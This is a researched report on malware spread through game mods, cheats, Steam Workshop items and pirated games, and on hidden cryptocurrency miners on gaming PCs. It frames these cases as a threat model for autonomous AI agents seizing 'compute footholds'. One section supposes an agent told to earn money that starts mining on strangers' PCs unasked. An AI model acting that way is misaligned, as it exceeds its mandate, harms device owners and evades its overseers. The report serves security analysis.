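# Game mods, cheats and anti-cheat drivers as a source of computing power for autonomous AI agents

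## What mods, cheats and anti-cheat software can do on a PC

A mod is a player-made addition or change to a computer game, such as a new map or a rewritten combat system. A cheat is software that gives a player an unfair advantage, such as seeing opponents through walls, usually by reading or changing the game's memory. Games install anti-cheat software to detect cheats. All three put other people's code on a player's PC, through game stores, mod sites, code hosts such as GitHub, links under videos and other channels. Criminals have used these channels to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, and have abused anti-cheat drivers to reach the most privileged level of Windows. AI systems can now carry out long computer tasks with little human help, which raises the question of whether such a system could get computing power in the same way.

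### Mods and cheats

Mods vary widely in what they can do. A mod that holds only textures or sounds is data that the game displays or plays. Other mods contain scripts, which some games run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them away from the player's files. Many popular mods, including those for the Java edition of *Minecraft*, contain compiled code that the game loads as part of itself. This code has all the game's permissions. On an ordinary Windows account, it can read the player's documents and browser files, open network connections, start other programs and use the graphics processor, normally without any prompt to the player. A mod needs administrator rights only if its installer has to change the system, for instance to add a driver.

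Cheats tend to need more access than mods do because they interfere with a program designed to keep them out. Some run as a separate program that reads the game's memory, others inject code into the game, and the most advanced load their own driver. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) mentions in passing that paid cheats contact the seller's server to check that the user has paid, and often have to keep that connection open during play. Buyers therefore expect a cheat to require high privileges, hide from other software and connect to a stranger's server. Malware posing as a cheat would do the same, so buyers would have little way to tell it from a real cheat.

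### User mode, kernel mode and signatures

Printing a page shows how Windows divides privileges. The player's text editor runs in user mode, where, according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, Windows gives each application a private range of memory addresses, so that one application cannot modify another's data and a crash affects only the application that crashed. The editor sends the page to the printer's driver. A driver is a program that the operating system loads to control hardware or provide a low-level service. Microsoft's *Types of windows drivers* places printer drivers in user mode too, but the printer driver has to pass the data to the USB port's driver, which runs in kernel mode, the most privileged level of the operating system.

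Code in kernel mode can see and change almost everything on the machine, because all kernel-mode code shares one address space. A crash in a kernel-mode USB driver therefore crashes all of Windows, whereas a player whose text editor crashes only loses unsaved work. A malicious kernel driver could read the editor's text and the browser's passwords, and interfere with the security software meant to catch it.

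Applications are less isolated from one another than this picture suggests. A program with sufficient rights can use ordinary Windows functions to access another program's memory, as debuggers and many cheats do. It can therefore do plenty of harm without running code in the kernel.

Before Windows loads the USB driver, it checks the driver's signature. Code signing attaches a cryptographic mark that shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. NIST (2018), the US standards agency, calls these two functions source authentication and data integrity. Microsoft (2013) warned that a valid signature "does not guarantee that the software is safe to run." An honest manufacturer can sign a USB driver that has a serious flaw, and the signature will still be valid. In vulnerable-driver abuse, an intruder loads a genuine signed driver with a known flaw to gain its kernel privileges.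 Intruders have done this with an anti-cheat driver. Cisco Talos' *Exploring malicious Windows drivers part 1* adds that attackers also write malicious drivers from scratch, and that these are hard to detect.

Windows will usually run an unsigned application, perhaps after a warning, but a kernel-mode driver on 64-bit Windows has needed a signature since Windows Vista. Since Windows 10, that signature must come from Microsoft's developer portal, according to Microsoft's *Driver signing*. Before signing a driver, Microsoft vets the publisher's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires compatibility test results (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*).

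Under an older, much looser scheme, outside certificate authorities gave driver publishers their own signing certificates, with what Waxman calls "zero assurances around the security and compatibility of kernel code", and thieves stole some of the keys. Microsoft ended the scheme in 2021 but kept trusting many drivers signed under it until an update in April 2026. Even now, each PC enforces the stricter rule only after a trial period, during which Windows logs offending drivers but still loads them. Waxman put the period at 100 hours of use and three restarts; Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* now gives 250 hours. Loading an offending driver during the trial restarts the count, so a PC whose owner depends on an old device that needs one may stay in the trial indefinitely.

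This policy covers only kernel drivers, so it does not apply to mods, cheats or cryptocurrency miners that run in user mode. It also sorts drivers mainly by who signed them, so a flawed driver with a valid Microsoft signature passes the signature check.

### Anti-cheat software

Developers put anti-cheat software in the kernel because any cheat with higher privileges can defeat a scanner that runs in user mode. Dorner and Klausner compared four systems that do this on Windows: BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat, FACEIT Anti-Cheat and Vanguard, which Riot Games makes for its own games. The usual design combines a user-mode component that runs close to the game with a kernel-mode driver. BattlEye, for example, has a client inside the game, a kernel driver, a background service that handles communication, and a component on the game server that can issue bans.

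Between them, the four systems scan the game's memory for known cheats and for code that doesn't belong there, and list running processes and loaded drivers. BattlEye also looks for open connections to the servers of known cheat sellers. Most of the systems collect hardware identifiers such as disk serial numbers, so that a banned player can't just open a new account on the same machine. BattlEye can also send new scanning code from its server and run it on the player's PC, so what the software does can change from one day to the next.

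The anti-cheat systems BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat load their drivers when the player launches a protected game. FACEIT and Vanguard load theirs when Windows starts, so that they can check every driver that loads later. Their drivers are therefore present even when nobody is playing.

Dorner and Klausner assessed how closely anti-cheat programs resemble a rootkit, malware that hides deep in a system and gives an outsider access to it. They gave one point for each of seven typical rootkit traits, including evasion, early start-up and sending information out, and counted a score of four or more as rootkit-like. FACEIT scored five, Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. The ranking deserves only modest weight because the seven traits count equally, a single point separates Vanguard from BattlEye, and much of the evidence comes from reverse engineers and cheat developers, since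 the makers publish little. The score also measures technique, not purpose, and players install these programs knowingly, or at least click through a notice. The comparison does establish that millions of players accept kernel-level software from a games company to join a match.

### Why gaming PCs attract people who want computing power

A graphics processor does many simple calculations at once. Games need this to draw a scene, and it also suits mining some cryptocurrencies and running AI models. Most office PCs have weak graphics processors, whereas gaming PCs have strong ones that sit idle for much of the day.

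Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. *Steam Hardware Survey* (Judd, 2026) reports that 72.3 percent of graphics processors in the November 2026 survey came from Nvidia, whose chips most AI software supports best. The memory on the graphics card matters even more for AI, since it limits the size of the model that the card can run at full speed, but the figures for memory are not very reliable. *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that in November 35.01 percent of systems had 8 GB, 20.81 percent had 12 GB, 17.07 percent had 16 GB and 2.32 percent had 24 GB. For July, however, *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that 16 GB was the most common size, at 25.9 percent, followed by 8 GB at 25.32 percent.

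Players do not replace their graphics cards with smaller ones at that rate. Judd suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory, and HotHardware had already attributed the July result to a quirk in the survey. Still, more than half of the surveyed machines had at least 8 GB in both months, though cards with 24 GB are rare.

The habits of PC owners matter as much as their hardware. People who play on a PC are used to downloading programs from strangers, approving requests for administrator rights and following guides that involve changing security settings. Legitimate companies have encouraged this. At the time of Dorner and Klausner's study, FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel, so that its anti-cheat software could monitor more. A player who has done that for a respectable tournament platform will not find it odd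 to see a similar instruction on a mod's download page.

### What counts as a compute foothold

Much malware on gaming PCs is not designed to use their computing power. This section uses the term "compute foothold" for intrusions that do use it. A compute foothold is control of another person's machine, without consent, that meets three conditions: unauthorised code runs on the machine, the code persists long enough to do the intruder's own computing work, and it does that work. Four cases show which intrusions qualify.

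| Case | Unauthorised code runs | It persists | It computes for someone else | Compute foothold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password stealer that runs once | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden miner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that only relays traffic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Volunteer computing program | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The password stealer is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from a machine. The thief wants the data, and the program may finish copying it within a minute. The theft can easily do more damage than a miner, but it gives the thief no computing power. If the program also leaves behind a remote-control tool, the thief can set up a foothold later, but does not have one until some work runs on the machine.

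Cryptojacking, the use of someone else's machine to mine cryptocurrency without consent, is the clearest example of a foothold. The miner produces the results of calculations, and it has to keep running to be worth anything. How long a foothold must last depends on the job. A miner that earns a few cents an hour has to survive restarts for weeks, but a task that takes one evening doesn't need to.

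The relay is the hardest of the four to classify. Criminals sell access to home internet connections so that their customers' traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. The relay code is unauthorised, may stay for years, and takes a little processor time to forward traffic. But customers are paying for the network address and do their own computation elsewhere. For the same reason, a botnet, a group of compromised machines controlled by someone other than their owners, need not be a collection of compute footholds. Dorner and Klausner note that operators rent botnets out to flood websites with traffic. This also uses the compromised machines' bandwidth far more than their processors.

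Volunteer computing programs, such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, use a PC's hardware the same way a miner does. They differ only in consent, because the owner chose the program and can remove it, so the first condition for a foothold is not met. It would be met if someone installed the same program on a stranger's PC without asking. Identifying the software on a machine is therefore not always enough to tell whether the machine hosts a foothold.

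### AI agents and the three actors

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it needs a processor with enough memory to hold the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without its developer's servers. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 4 GB, so it fits on a gaming PC's 8 GB graphics card with room to work. A model with 70 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up 35 GB, which is too much even for a 24 GB card, and the largest open-weight models are many times larger still.

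An agent does not have to run on the PC it controls, because its model can run in a data centre and send commands remotely. The agent could use its access to the PC for inference, or for other work such as mining cryptocurrency to earn money. It self-replicates only when it puts a working copy of a model and its supporting software on another machine.

Three easily confused kinds of actor could be behind a foothold that involves AI. The first is a criminal who uses AI as a tool. The criminal picks the victims and runs the operation, and a model writes or repairs some of the code. Without the model, the crime would continue more slowly. The second is an agent that someone releases to take over machines, leaving it to find its own targets and choose its own steps. The third is an agent that takes computing power without being asked, perhaps because it would help with some other task its user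 or developer gave it.

The last two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose someone tells an agent to earn as much money as it can, and it starts mining on strangers' PCs. If the person neither asked for this nor expected it, the agent acted on its own initiative. If the person expected it and did nothing to prevent it, the case is closer to a released agent. A forensic examiner with only the victim's PC could not tell which it was, because the same miner leaves the same files and processes whoever put it there. To find out, investigators would need the person's instructions and the agent's logs.

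## How malicious code has reached players through mods, cheats and games

Very few players can check the code in a game, mod or cheat before they run it. They rely instead on signs such as the store that offers it, the modder's name, the number of people who recommend it or a video of it working. Criminals fake or exploit all of these signs. Most of the cases below are from 2025 and 2026.

### Games on Steam

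On 11 March 2026, Kotaku reported, the FBI published an alert about Steam games that contained malware. Players have good reason to trust games on Steam, because Valve reviews them before release and Steam handles payment, downloads and updates. The FBI's Seattle office was looking for people who had installed *BlockBlasters*, *Chemia*, *Dashverse*, *Lampy*, *Lunara*, *PirateFi* or *Tokenova*, and believed the culprit had mainly targeted players between May 2024 and January 2026. Kotaku counted seven games, while Security Affairs' *FBI launches inquiry into Steam games spreading malware* listed eight, probably because the FBI gave *Dashverse* together with a second name, *DashFPS*.

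Some of these games were harmless until a later update added malicious code, according to ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns Gamers of Malware Hidden in Steam Games* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team. A review before release cannot catch code added afterward. Steam normally downloads updates automatically, so players who had installed the harmless version could receive the malicious one without visiting a strange website or approving anything new.

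The malware stole personal data from web browsers and money from cryptocurrency wallets. ThaiCERT put one streamer's loss at $32,000 and total losses from *BlockBlasters* at up to $150,000.

In July 2026 federal agents arrested a 21-year-old Florida man over the scheme. WPLG Local 10's *Feds accuse Broward man in video game malware conspiracy* (2026) first reported the criminal complaint, in which FBI agents accuse him of financing and obtaining the malware and then helping to market the infected games. The agents did not name Steam in the complaint, but all four games WSVN lists from it also appear in the FBI's March notice. According to WSVN, the malware collected login details, which the group used to get into victims' wallets.

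The complaint also has the best available figures for scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida man arrested after allegedly stealing $220,000 in crypto*, it alleges that malware in eight games infected around 8,000 devices and was used to steal at least $220,000 from roughly 80 wallets between May 2024 and February 2026. Investigators reached the suspect by tracing stolen bitcoin to more than 150 gift cards. A court has yet to test these allegations. If they are correct, and the high estimate for *BlockBlasters* is too, about two-thirds of the money came from that game.

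### Mods from the Steam Workshop

The Steam Workshop is the part of Steam where players share mods, maps and other additions to a game. A player subscribes to an item with a click, and Steam downloads it. Because the Workshop feels like part of the game, players tend to give a stranger's upload some of the trust they have in the developer. Many also assume, usually correctly, that a map contains only scenery.

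In July 2026, several players of *Meccha Chameleon*, a multiplayer game from a small studio, noticed a command window flash up while a Workshop map was loading. An independent reverse engineer known as Feint published an analysis of the map on 23 July, according to CyberInsider. Hidden code in the map used a flaw in the game's mod-loading system to run malware on the player's PC.

The map, *Laser Tag Neon*, had passed Workshop review, according to Feint's account in PC Gamer's *Fixes roll out after Meccha Chameleon servers infected with malware, Discord hacked*. Someone then uploaded another malicious map, *Chroma Grid Arena*, in its place. HotHardware's *These Popular Steam Workshop Custom Maps Secretly Install PC Malware* reports that both maps contained remote access trojans (malware that lets an outsider control a PC) alongside files that worked normally in the game.

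Фазлієва (2026) reports in *Meccha Chameleon Developers Warn About Dangerous Mods on Steam Workshop* that the developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it and found no sign of tampering in the official game files. The developers warned that the malware could have let attackers steal passwords or open personal files. Attackers also took over the game's Discord chat server. HotHardware linked the takeover to the maps, reporting that a developer lost control of his Discord account while investigating them, but Фазлієва describes it as a separate incident. There is no public count of victims. Steam removed the known malicious maps, but CyberInsider noted that similar ones kept appearing.

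*People Playground*, a physics game about tormenting ragdoll figures, was more exposed from the start because its mods could contain code that the game would run. It was attacked twice in 2026, first through a malicious mod uploaded on 30 January. The mod replaced other mods with copies of itself and got into the Workshop's top-rated list, so choosing only highly rated mods would not have protected players and may have increased their risk. Kotaku suggested that the mod's place on the list may explain how it reached so many players so quickly.

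The January mod seems to have damaged only game files and mod lists, but the one that struck on 21 September did more. Gach (2026) reports in *Steam Hit Gets Attacked By Malware Twice In One Year* that the developer, who goes by mestiez, took the Workshop offline and told players to delete all their mods and leave the game closed. Mestiez first wrote that the malware did not steal passwords, then deleted the statement and advised players to change the passwords for all their important accounts.

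A Reddit user who examined the September mod found that it took over the victim's Steam account and used it to publish new copies of itself, along with the victim's personal information. Each new copy therefore came from the account of a real player with a history on Steam. Gamereactor's *People Playground Blocks Mods After Second Malware Scare* (2026) reports that the mod also deleted files from several games and sent slurs to the victim's friends. Nobody has explained how its author could have made money from this, and it looks like vandalism.

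The studio responded with a version of the game that runs no mods. In October it let players share contraptions (machines they build inside the game) again, but it has kept code mods disabled while it works on a replacement system (Foster, 2026, *People Playground 1.28 Restores Workshop For Contraptions*).

At least four other Steam titles had similar trouble. In April 2026 the makers of the zombie game *Project Zomboid* banned 14 Workshop mods. PC Gamer reported that players had complained about one of them, and that the studio found it contained deliberately unreadable code and created malicious files outside the game's folder. A search then turned up the other 13. Lucas reports in *Project Zomboid Bans Steam Workshop Mods That Were Quietly "Generating Malicious Code"* that all 14 came from the same author and had reached between 50 and 2,200 devices. At that point the studio did not know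 everything the files did.

Kicevski (2026) reports in *Stick Fight's Steam Workshop Is Temporarily Closed After Malware Found* that the developers of *Stick Fight: The Game* closed its Workshop in August after finding malware in a player's map. The developers of the horror game *Content Warning* closed its Workshop in October and asked players to delete every mod they had downloaded, according to kamenoko (2026) in *怪異撮影協力ホラー『Content Warning』悪意あるコンテンツ混入によりSteamワークショップ一時閉鎖*.

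The fourth title, Wallpaper Engine, is a program for putting animated backgrounds on the Windows desktop, rather than a game. Its users share backgrounds through the Workshop. TechRadar's *Gamers beware* reports that the security company Kaspersky found dozens of malicious wallpapers there, in a campaign that had been running since at least late 2025. Most of the victims were apparently in Russia and China. The attackers did not need a software flaw, because one type of wallpaper is a Windows application that Wallpaper Engine runs, as ThaiCERT's *Steam Workshop Used to Distribute Malware Through Wallpaper Engine* (2026) explains. People who think of wallpaper as a picture would not expect it to install a backdoor or put their Steam account at risk.

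### Mod sites and the names of known modders

Many mods come from independent websites, some of them decades old. Regular visitors know the popular modders by name and install their updates without much thought, so an attacker who gets into a modder's account can exploit that trust.

The best-known case dates from June 2023, when *Minecraft* players found malware, which they named Fractureiser, in mods and plugins on the long-established sites CurseForge and Bukkit. Some of the infected mods were included in popular modpacks, which install many mods together, so players received them without choosing them. Community volunteers who analysed the malware found that it stole browser passwords and login sessions for *Minecraft*, Microsoft and Discord accounts. It also replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard so that payments would go to the attacker. Fractureiser tried to infect other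 Java files on the PC too, so a modder whose PC was infected could spread it in the next release of a legitimate mod.

In a similar case, community groups for players of *The Sims* began to warn on 1 March 2026 that attackers had got into several creators' accounts on the site ModTheSims and altered their uploads. TheSimsTree's *New ModTheSims Malware Warning* (2026) describes the addition as a script that would download files from another website. It is unclear what those files were for or how many players installed them. The warnings came from moderators and fans who had looked inside the altered mods.

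### Fake mods and cheats on code hosts and video sites

GitHub lets anyone publish a software project, and visitors judge an unfamiliar one partly by how many stars other users have given it. Attackers can copy the name of an existing tool, or invent one, and make the project look popular without breaking into a real mod or account. Cheats make good bait because players already expect them to behave much like malware.

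Hořejší and Terefos (2025) traced one such campaign for the security company Check Point in *Fake Minecraft mods distributed by the Stargazers Ghost Network*. The network is a group of GitHub accounts whose operators distribute malware as a service. The campaign's fake downloads used the names of Oringo and Taunahi, two *Minecraft* cheat tools. The malware arrived in three stages, and the first two worked only on a PC with *Minecraft* installed, so the attackers were targeting players. The third stage stole data. It could take screenshots and copy the clipboard, the list of running programs and the PC's internet address (The Hacker News, 2025).

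Check Point's researchers estimated that the campaign had reached more than 1,500 devices. They suspected a Russian-speaking author because the files contained Russian text and the attacker's edits carried a matching time zone. Many of the victims were probably young, because about 65 percent of the game's players are under 21, according to Check Point's *Minecraft Players Targeted in Sophisticated Malware Campaign*.

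The network had reached far more machines the year before. Check Point Research found that a campaign that began in June 2024 had infected over 17,000 machines with malware built on Godot, a free game engine. In September and October of that year, the network spread the malware through about 200 GitHub repositories, or project pages, and used more than 225 accounts to make them look legitimate.

WeedHack, which also targets *Minecraft* players, is much larger than either. McAfee's *New Malware Targeting Minecraft Infects 2K Daily, and Teens are Becoming Attackers* reports 116,464 victims since January 2026, with another 2,000 to 3,000 a day. At that pace the total would double in six to eight weeks. McAfee found more than 3,820 malicious files and over 240 download addresses. The United States had the most victims, followed by Germany.

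WeedHack is a service that lets people without technical skill run their own attacks and control strangers' gaming PCs. Anyone can sign up for the free version, and the paid one starts at $5 a month, or $24.99 for life. Customers can view a victim's screen, webcam and files through a web page, according to Help Net Security's *Malware campaign targeting Minecraft users infects over 116,000 systems*. McAfee's researchers were startled to find teenagers among the customers, some of whom used it to harass and bully other teenagers.

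The customers reach players through search engines and YouTube. HotHardware's *Fake Minecraft Mods Infect 116K Systems With WeedHack Malware* describes how attackers manipulated search results for mods that had only a GitHub page. Others made YouTube videos. *Scammers target Minecraft fans with malware*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes these as polished, with careful editing and background music. One had more than 7,500 views, and comments under some said the files were safe.

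On 1 December 2026 the software security company JFrog reported an even bigger advertising effort. It found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and demonstrations, which linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. All of them promoted supposed cheats, bots and similar tools. Because JFrog counted advertisements and has no figure for infected machines, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) notes, its numbers cannot be compared with McAfee's 116,464 victims.

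In the latest wave, a new repository appeared roughly every half minute for about 11 hours, far faster than people could have written the pages by hand. The GitHub accounts were weeks old, but they had given one another around 340,000 stars, or about 200 for each repository. The Hugging Face accounts were older, and the attackers appear to have hijacked some of them. Hugging Face was useful to the attackers simply as a respectable web host, since it can host ordinary web pages that don't use AI.

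JFrog traced one advertisement for a tool for *Roblox*, a platform where players make and share games, to a download page with several apparent signs of safety. The page listed a checksum, a short code computed from a file, which matched the download but proved only that visitors would get the file on offer. It also had a badge claiming a clean result from 72 antivirus scanners, with no scan report to support it. The download contained an infostealer that looked for browser passwords and cookies, login sessions for *Roblox* and Steam, clipboard text and screenshots. JFrog could not match it to any known family of malware.

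GitHub had already removed an earlier wave of about 500 repositories, and the attackers had replaced them within days.

Attackers have also used AI to write this kind of advertisement. Trend Micro found fake GitHub repositories in 2025 that relied heavily on AI-generated text and posed as cheats, cracked software and cryptocurrency tools. People ran the operation, which delivered Lumma Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent.

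### What the malware did once it was running

| Case | Reported scale | Reported payload | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam games, 2024–2026 | About 8,000 devices (alleged) | Theft of logins and cryptocurrency | FBI |
| Wallpaper Engine, from late 2025 | Dozens of wallpapers | Steam account theft, backdoors | Kaspersky |
| *Project Zomboid*, April 2026 | 50 to 2,200 devices | Malicious files, purpose unclear | Players, then the studio |
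| *Meccha Chameleon*, July 2026 | Two maps, no victim count | Remote access, possible password theft | Players, then Feint |
| *People Playground*, September 2026 | No victim count | Deleted files, exposed personal information | The developer |
| Fractureiser, 2023 | Mods on two sites | Theft of logins and cryptocurrency | *Minecraft* community |
| ModTheSims, March 2026 | Several creators' accounts | Downloader, purpose unclear | *Sims* community |
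| Fake *Minecraft* cheats, 2025 | More than 1,500 devices (estimate) | Data theft | Check Point |
| WeedHack, 2026 | 116,464 victims | Data theft, remote access | McAfee |
| Fake cheats on Hugging Face and GitHub, 2026 | 5,060 pages, no victim count | Data theft | JFrog |

Most of these payloads stole data, and researchers did not report that any of them used players' computers for mining or other computing work.

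The money helps explain why attackers prefer theft to mining. If the FBI's figures are right, the thieves behind the Steam games emptied about one wallet for every hundred infected devices and took an average of $2,750 from each wallet. That comes to $27.50 per infected device, not counting any money from selling stolen logins. A hidden miner earning, say, five cents an hour would have to run for 550 hours to make as much. Being discovered the next day also matters little to a thief who already has the player's passwords.

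Blitz, Windows malware from 2024 and 2025, spread in game cheats to which its developer had added a backdoor, and used Hugging Face to fetch further malware and receive commands, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Gurucul's *Blitz malware* (2025) notes that it also installed a program to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The developer announced in May 2025 that they were quitting, and Hugging Face locked the developer's account.

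Another supposed case of mining looks doubtful. Kotaku's article on the first *People Playground* attack mentions 2022 reports that mods for the city-building game *Cities: Skylines* contained bitcoin miners and keyloggers, which record what someone types. But the game's developer, Colossal Order, investigated at the time and found nothing that serious, according to Kotaku Australia. The company removed one of the mods because it fetched updates directly from GitHub without the player's knowledge, which could have let in malicious software later.

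The table probably still understates mining. It lists cases that made the news, and a streamer who loses $32,000 is more likely to make the news than a player whose PC fan gets louder because of a hidden miner. Researchers also don't always see everything an attacker installs. JFrog's team, for example, examined the infostealer but did not contact the attacker's servers, so it could not see what would have happened on a victim's PC.

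Remote access tools are more useful than infostealers to anyone who wants computing power. WeedHack's customers can already browse the files on a victim's PC from a web page. If they can also start programs on it, as remote access tools commonly allow, they could use its computing power without tricking the player again.

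## Mining and botnets on players' machines

A hidden miner earns so little per machine that mining is profitable only on many machines or powerful ones, and criminals have looked for both among players. Other criminals have sought players' internet connections to flood a target with traffic or to hide the source of their own traffic.

### Miners in pirated games

Many people who install pirated games ignore antivirus warnings, because the crack (altered code that lets the game run without payment) tends to trigger them even when it is harmless.

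In June 2021 the antivirus company Avast published an analysis of Crackonosh, malware that came with cracked copies of popular software. Hackread describes the infected downloads as pirated versions of popular games. Avast learned of the malware from customers whose Avast antivirus had disappeared. Crackonosh deleted several antivirus products, turned off Windows' own protection and automatic updates, and installed XMRig, a common program for mining Monero. Monero suits criminals who control thousands of ordinary PCs, because ordinary processors can mine it competitively and its payments are hard for outsiders to trace.

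Gen Digital's *Crackonosh* reports 222,000 infected devices, with still about a thousand detections a day in May 2021. Avast started counting in December 2020, but the malware had been around since at least June 2018, so the total leaves out most of the campaign, and presumably also PCs that never had Avast's software. The researchers found several of the operators' wallets but payment statistics for only one, which had received 9,000 Monero, worth over $2 million at the time. They also scanned the internet for PCs that answered Crackonosh's update messages and found only about 370, probably because home routers hide most PCs from such scans.

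StaryDobry, which Kaspersky detected on 31 December 2024, was a shorter and more selective campaign. According to Kaspersky's *StaryDobry ruins New Year’s Eve, delivering miner instead of presents*, the attackers had uploaded infected copies of *BeamNG.drive*, *Garry's Mod*, *Dyson Sphere Program*, *Universe Sandbox* and *Plutocracy* to torrent sites around September. Kaspersky explains in a shorter account that the attackers' server did not send the command to download and start the miner until New Year's Eve. The campaign then ran for a month.

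Its miner, a modified XMRig, started only on PCs with at least eight processor cores. Many gaming PCs meet that requirement, unlike many cheap office machines. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers wanted powerful gaming machines that could sustain mining. Most of the infections were in Russia, with others in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Germany and Brazil. A few were inside organisations, presumably because someone had installed a pirated game on a work computer.

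Kaspersky published neither a victim total nor an earnings estimate for StaryDobry. Crackonosh's operators used public mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the reward. Some pools let anyone see what a wallet has received, so part of Crackonosh's income was visible. StaryDobry's operators ran their own pool server, so outsiders could not look up their earnings this way.

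### Miners in mods, cheats and PC utilities

Miners have also come with mods and cheats, and once with the anti-cheat software of the gaming league ESEA. In January 2026 McAfee found 443 malicious archives circulating under more than 1,700 names. Tyagi's *AI Wrote This Malware* lists game mods, cheats and tools for running scripts in *Roblox* among the disguises, along with AI image generators, VPNs and graphics drivers. Some archives posed as infostealers and infected the machines of people who meant to use them. About 61 of the roughly 100 download links led to files on Discord.

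One archive, which posed as a mod menu for *GTA Online*, installed two miners. The first used the processor to mine a currency called Zephyr, and the second used the graphics card to mine Ravencoin. Most of the other archives also delivered miners, but a few delivered infostealers.

The operators had their Ravencoin earnings converted to bitcoin, whose payments anyone can follow. Seven of their bitcoin wallets had received about $11,500. Tyagi estimates that the campaign made nearly double that, because earnings in other currencies are harder to trace. McAfee had been detecting versions of the malware since December 2024, so even $23,000 would be a small income for more than a year's work.

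Comments in the scripts suggest that a language model wrote part of the code. One refers to "your GitHub URL", as a chatbot would when explaining a script to the person who asked for it. Here criminals used AI as a tool, and Tyagi reports no sign that a model chose the victims or ran the operation.

Microsoft (2026) described a mining campaign in which attackers built fake download pages for six free PC utilities. The utilities included HWMonitor, which displays a PC's temperatures, FurMark, which puts a graphics card under heavy load to test it, and Display Driver Uninstaller, which removes graphics drivers. People who build or tune gaming PCs use all three, so the campaign probably reached many players. Microsoft had identified more than 150 malicious domains since March 2026.

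Victims found the pages through manipulated search results, and some apparently through AI chatbots. Microsoft cites reports from April 2026 that people who asked chatbots where to download software received links to the attackers' sites. Scan records for those sites also include references to chatbot conversations as a possible source of visitors. Microsoft does not say how many victims came through chatbots, and it cautions that its example does not show a systemic problem with any particular AI service.

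The download contained the real utility and malware that installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program, and connected it to the attackers. The attackers used ScreenConnect to install a program that reported on the PC's processor, memory and graphics card, including whether the card was separate or built into the processor, how busy it was, and how long the owner had been away. The program then downloaded one of three miners designed mainly for graphics cards, and it stopped mining when the owner came back or something else needed the card.

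Microsoft says the attackers appear to focus on machines with higher mining value. It does not report that they avoided weaker ones, and it publishes no victim count or earnings. The choice of utilities would have filtered out many weaker machines anyway, since hardly anyone downloads a graphics-card stress test for an office laptop.

Because the remote connection stays open, the attackers could later steal data or install ransomware. They also have a record of which PCs contain good graphics cards and when those cards sit idle. That record would be as useful for other work on graphics cards as it is for mining.

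### What one infected PC earns

Among these campaigns, only Crackonosh has published figures for both victims and income. Dividing one by the other gives the average income from a PC over the whole time it was infected:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{222{,}000\ \text{PCs}} \approx \$9\ \text{per PC}$$

The thieves behind the infected Steam games took about three times as much per device, if the FBI's allegations are correct.

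Monthly income depends on how long the average PC stayed infected, which Avast did not report. The table shows monthly income for three possible durations, the longest being the full known length of the campaign. The last column shows how many PCs an operator would need to have infected at once to earn $10,000 a month.

| Average infection | Income per PC per month | PCs needed for $10,000 a month |
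|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3.00 | 3,300 |
| 1 year | $0.75 | 13,300 |
| 3 years | $0.25 | 40,000 |

With shorter infections, the operator needs fewer PCs at once but has to replace them more often. All three rows require about 13,300 new infections a year, which is $120,000 divided by $9 per PC. An individual could not reach that number by tricking people one at a time. The operator would need something that spreads by itself or that many people want to download, such as a popular pirated game.

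The $9 of income per PC is a rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower. Avast's count misses many infected PCs, which makes the estimate too high, while the missing wallets make it too low. The $2 million also values every coin at the June 2021 price of about $222. Monero had been much cheaper for most of the campaign, so operators who sold their coins as they earned them would have made less.

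Even so, the result suggests that five cents an hour, the rate used earlier to compare mining with theft, is high for a miner that uses only the processor. A PC that earned $9 in a year by mining four hours a day would have made about 0.6 cents an hour. At $9 per PC, earning the $11,500 in the wallets that Tyagi traced would have taken about 1,300 infected PCs.

Good graphics cards should earn more, which is presumably why the attackers in Microsoft's report looked for them. Nobody has published the income per PC from such a campaign.

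Some criminals infect servers instead of home PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign, tracked since April 2026, in which most victims seemed to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Servers usually run day and night, so an operator who uses them needs fewer machines than one who relies on players' PCs.

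### Flooding attacks and the *Minecraft* business

Botnets have a long history with games, mostly as a means of attacking them. In a flooding attack, or distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many compromised machines send traffic to one target at once until real users can't reach it.

The Mirai botnet grew out of competition between *Minecraft* servers. Players can join servers that other people run, and the owners of popular ones charge for extras such as a plot of land in the game. Some owners made $100,000 a month in the summer, according to a Wired article quoted in Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet*. When a server goes down, its players tend to move to another, so an owner can gain customers by knocking a competitor offline.

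Three friends in their early twenties, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai in 2016 to gain an advantage in this business, PBS reports. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) found that Jha and White used it mainly against game servers, especially *Minecraft* servers. The attacks reached 1.1 terabits per second, a record at the time. Jha then posted the code on a criminal forum, and others have used versions of it ever since.

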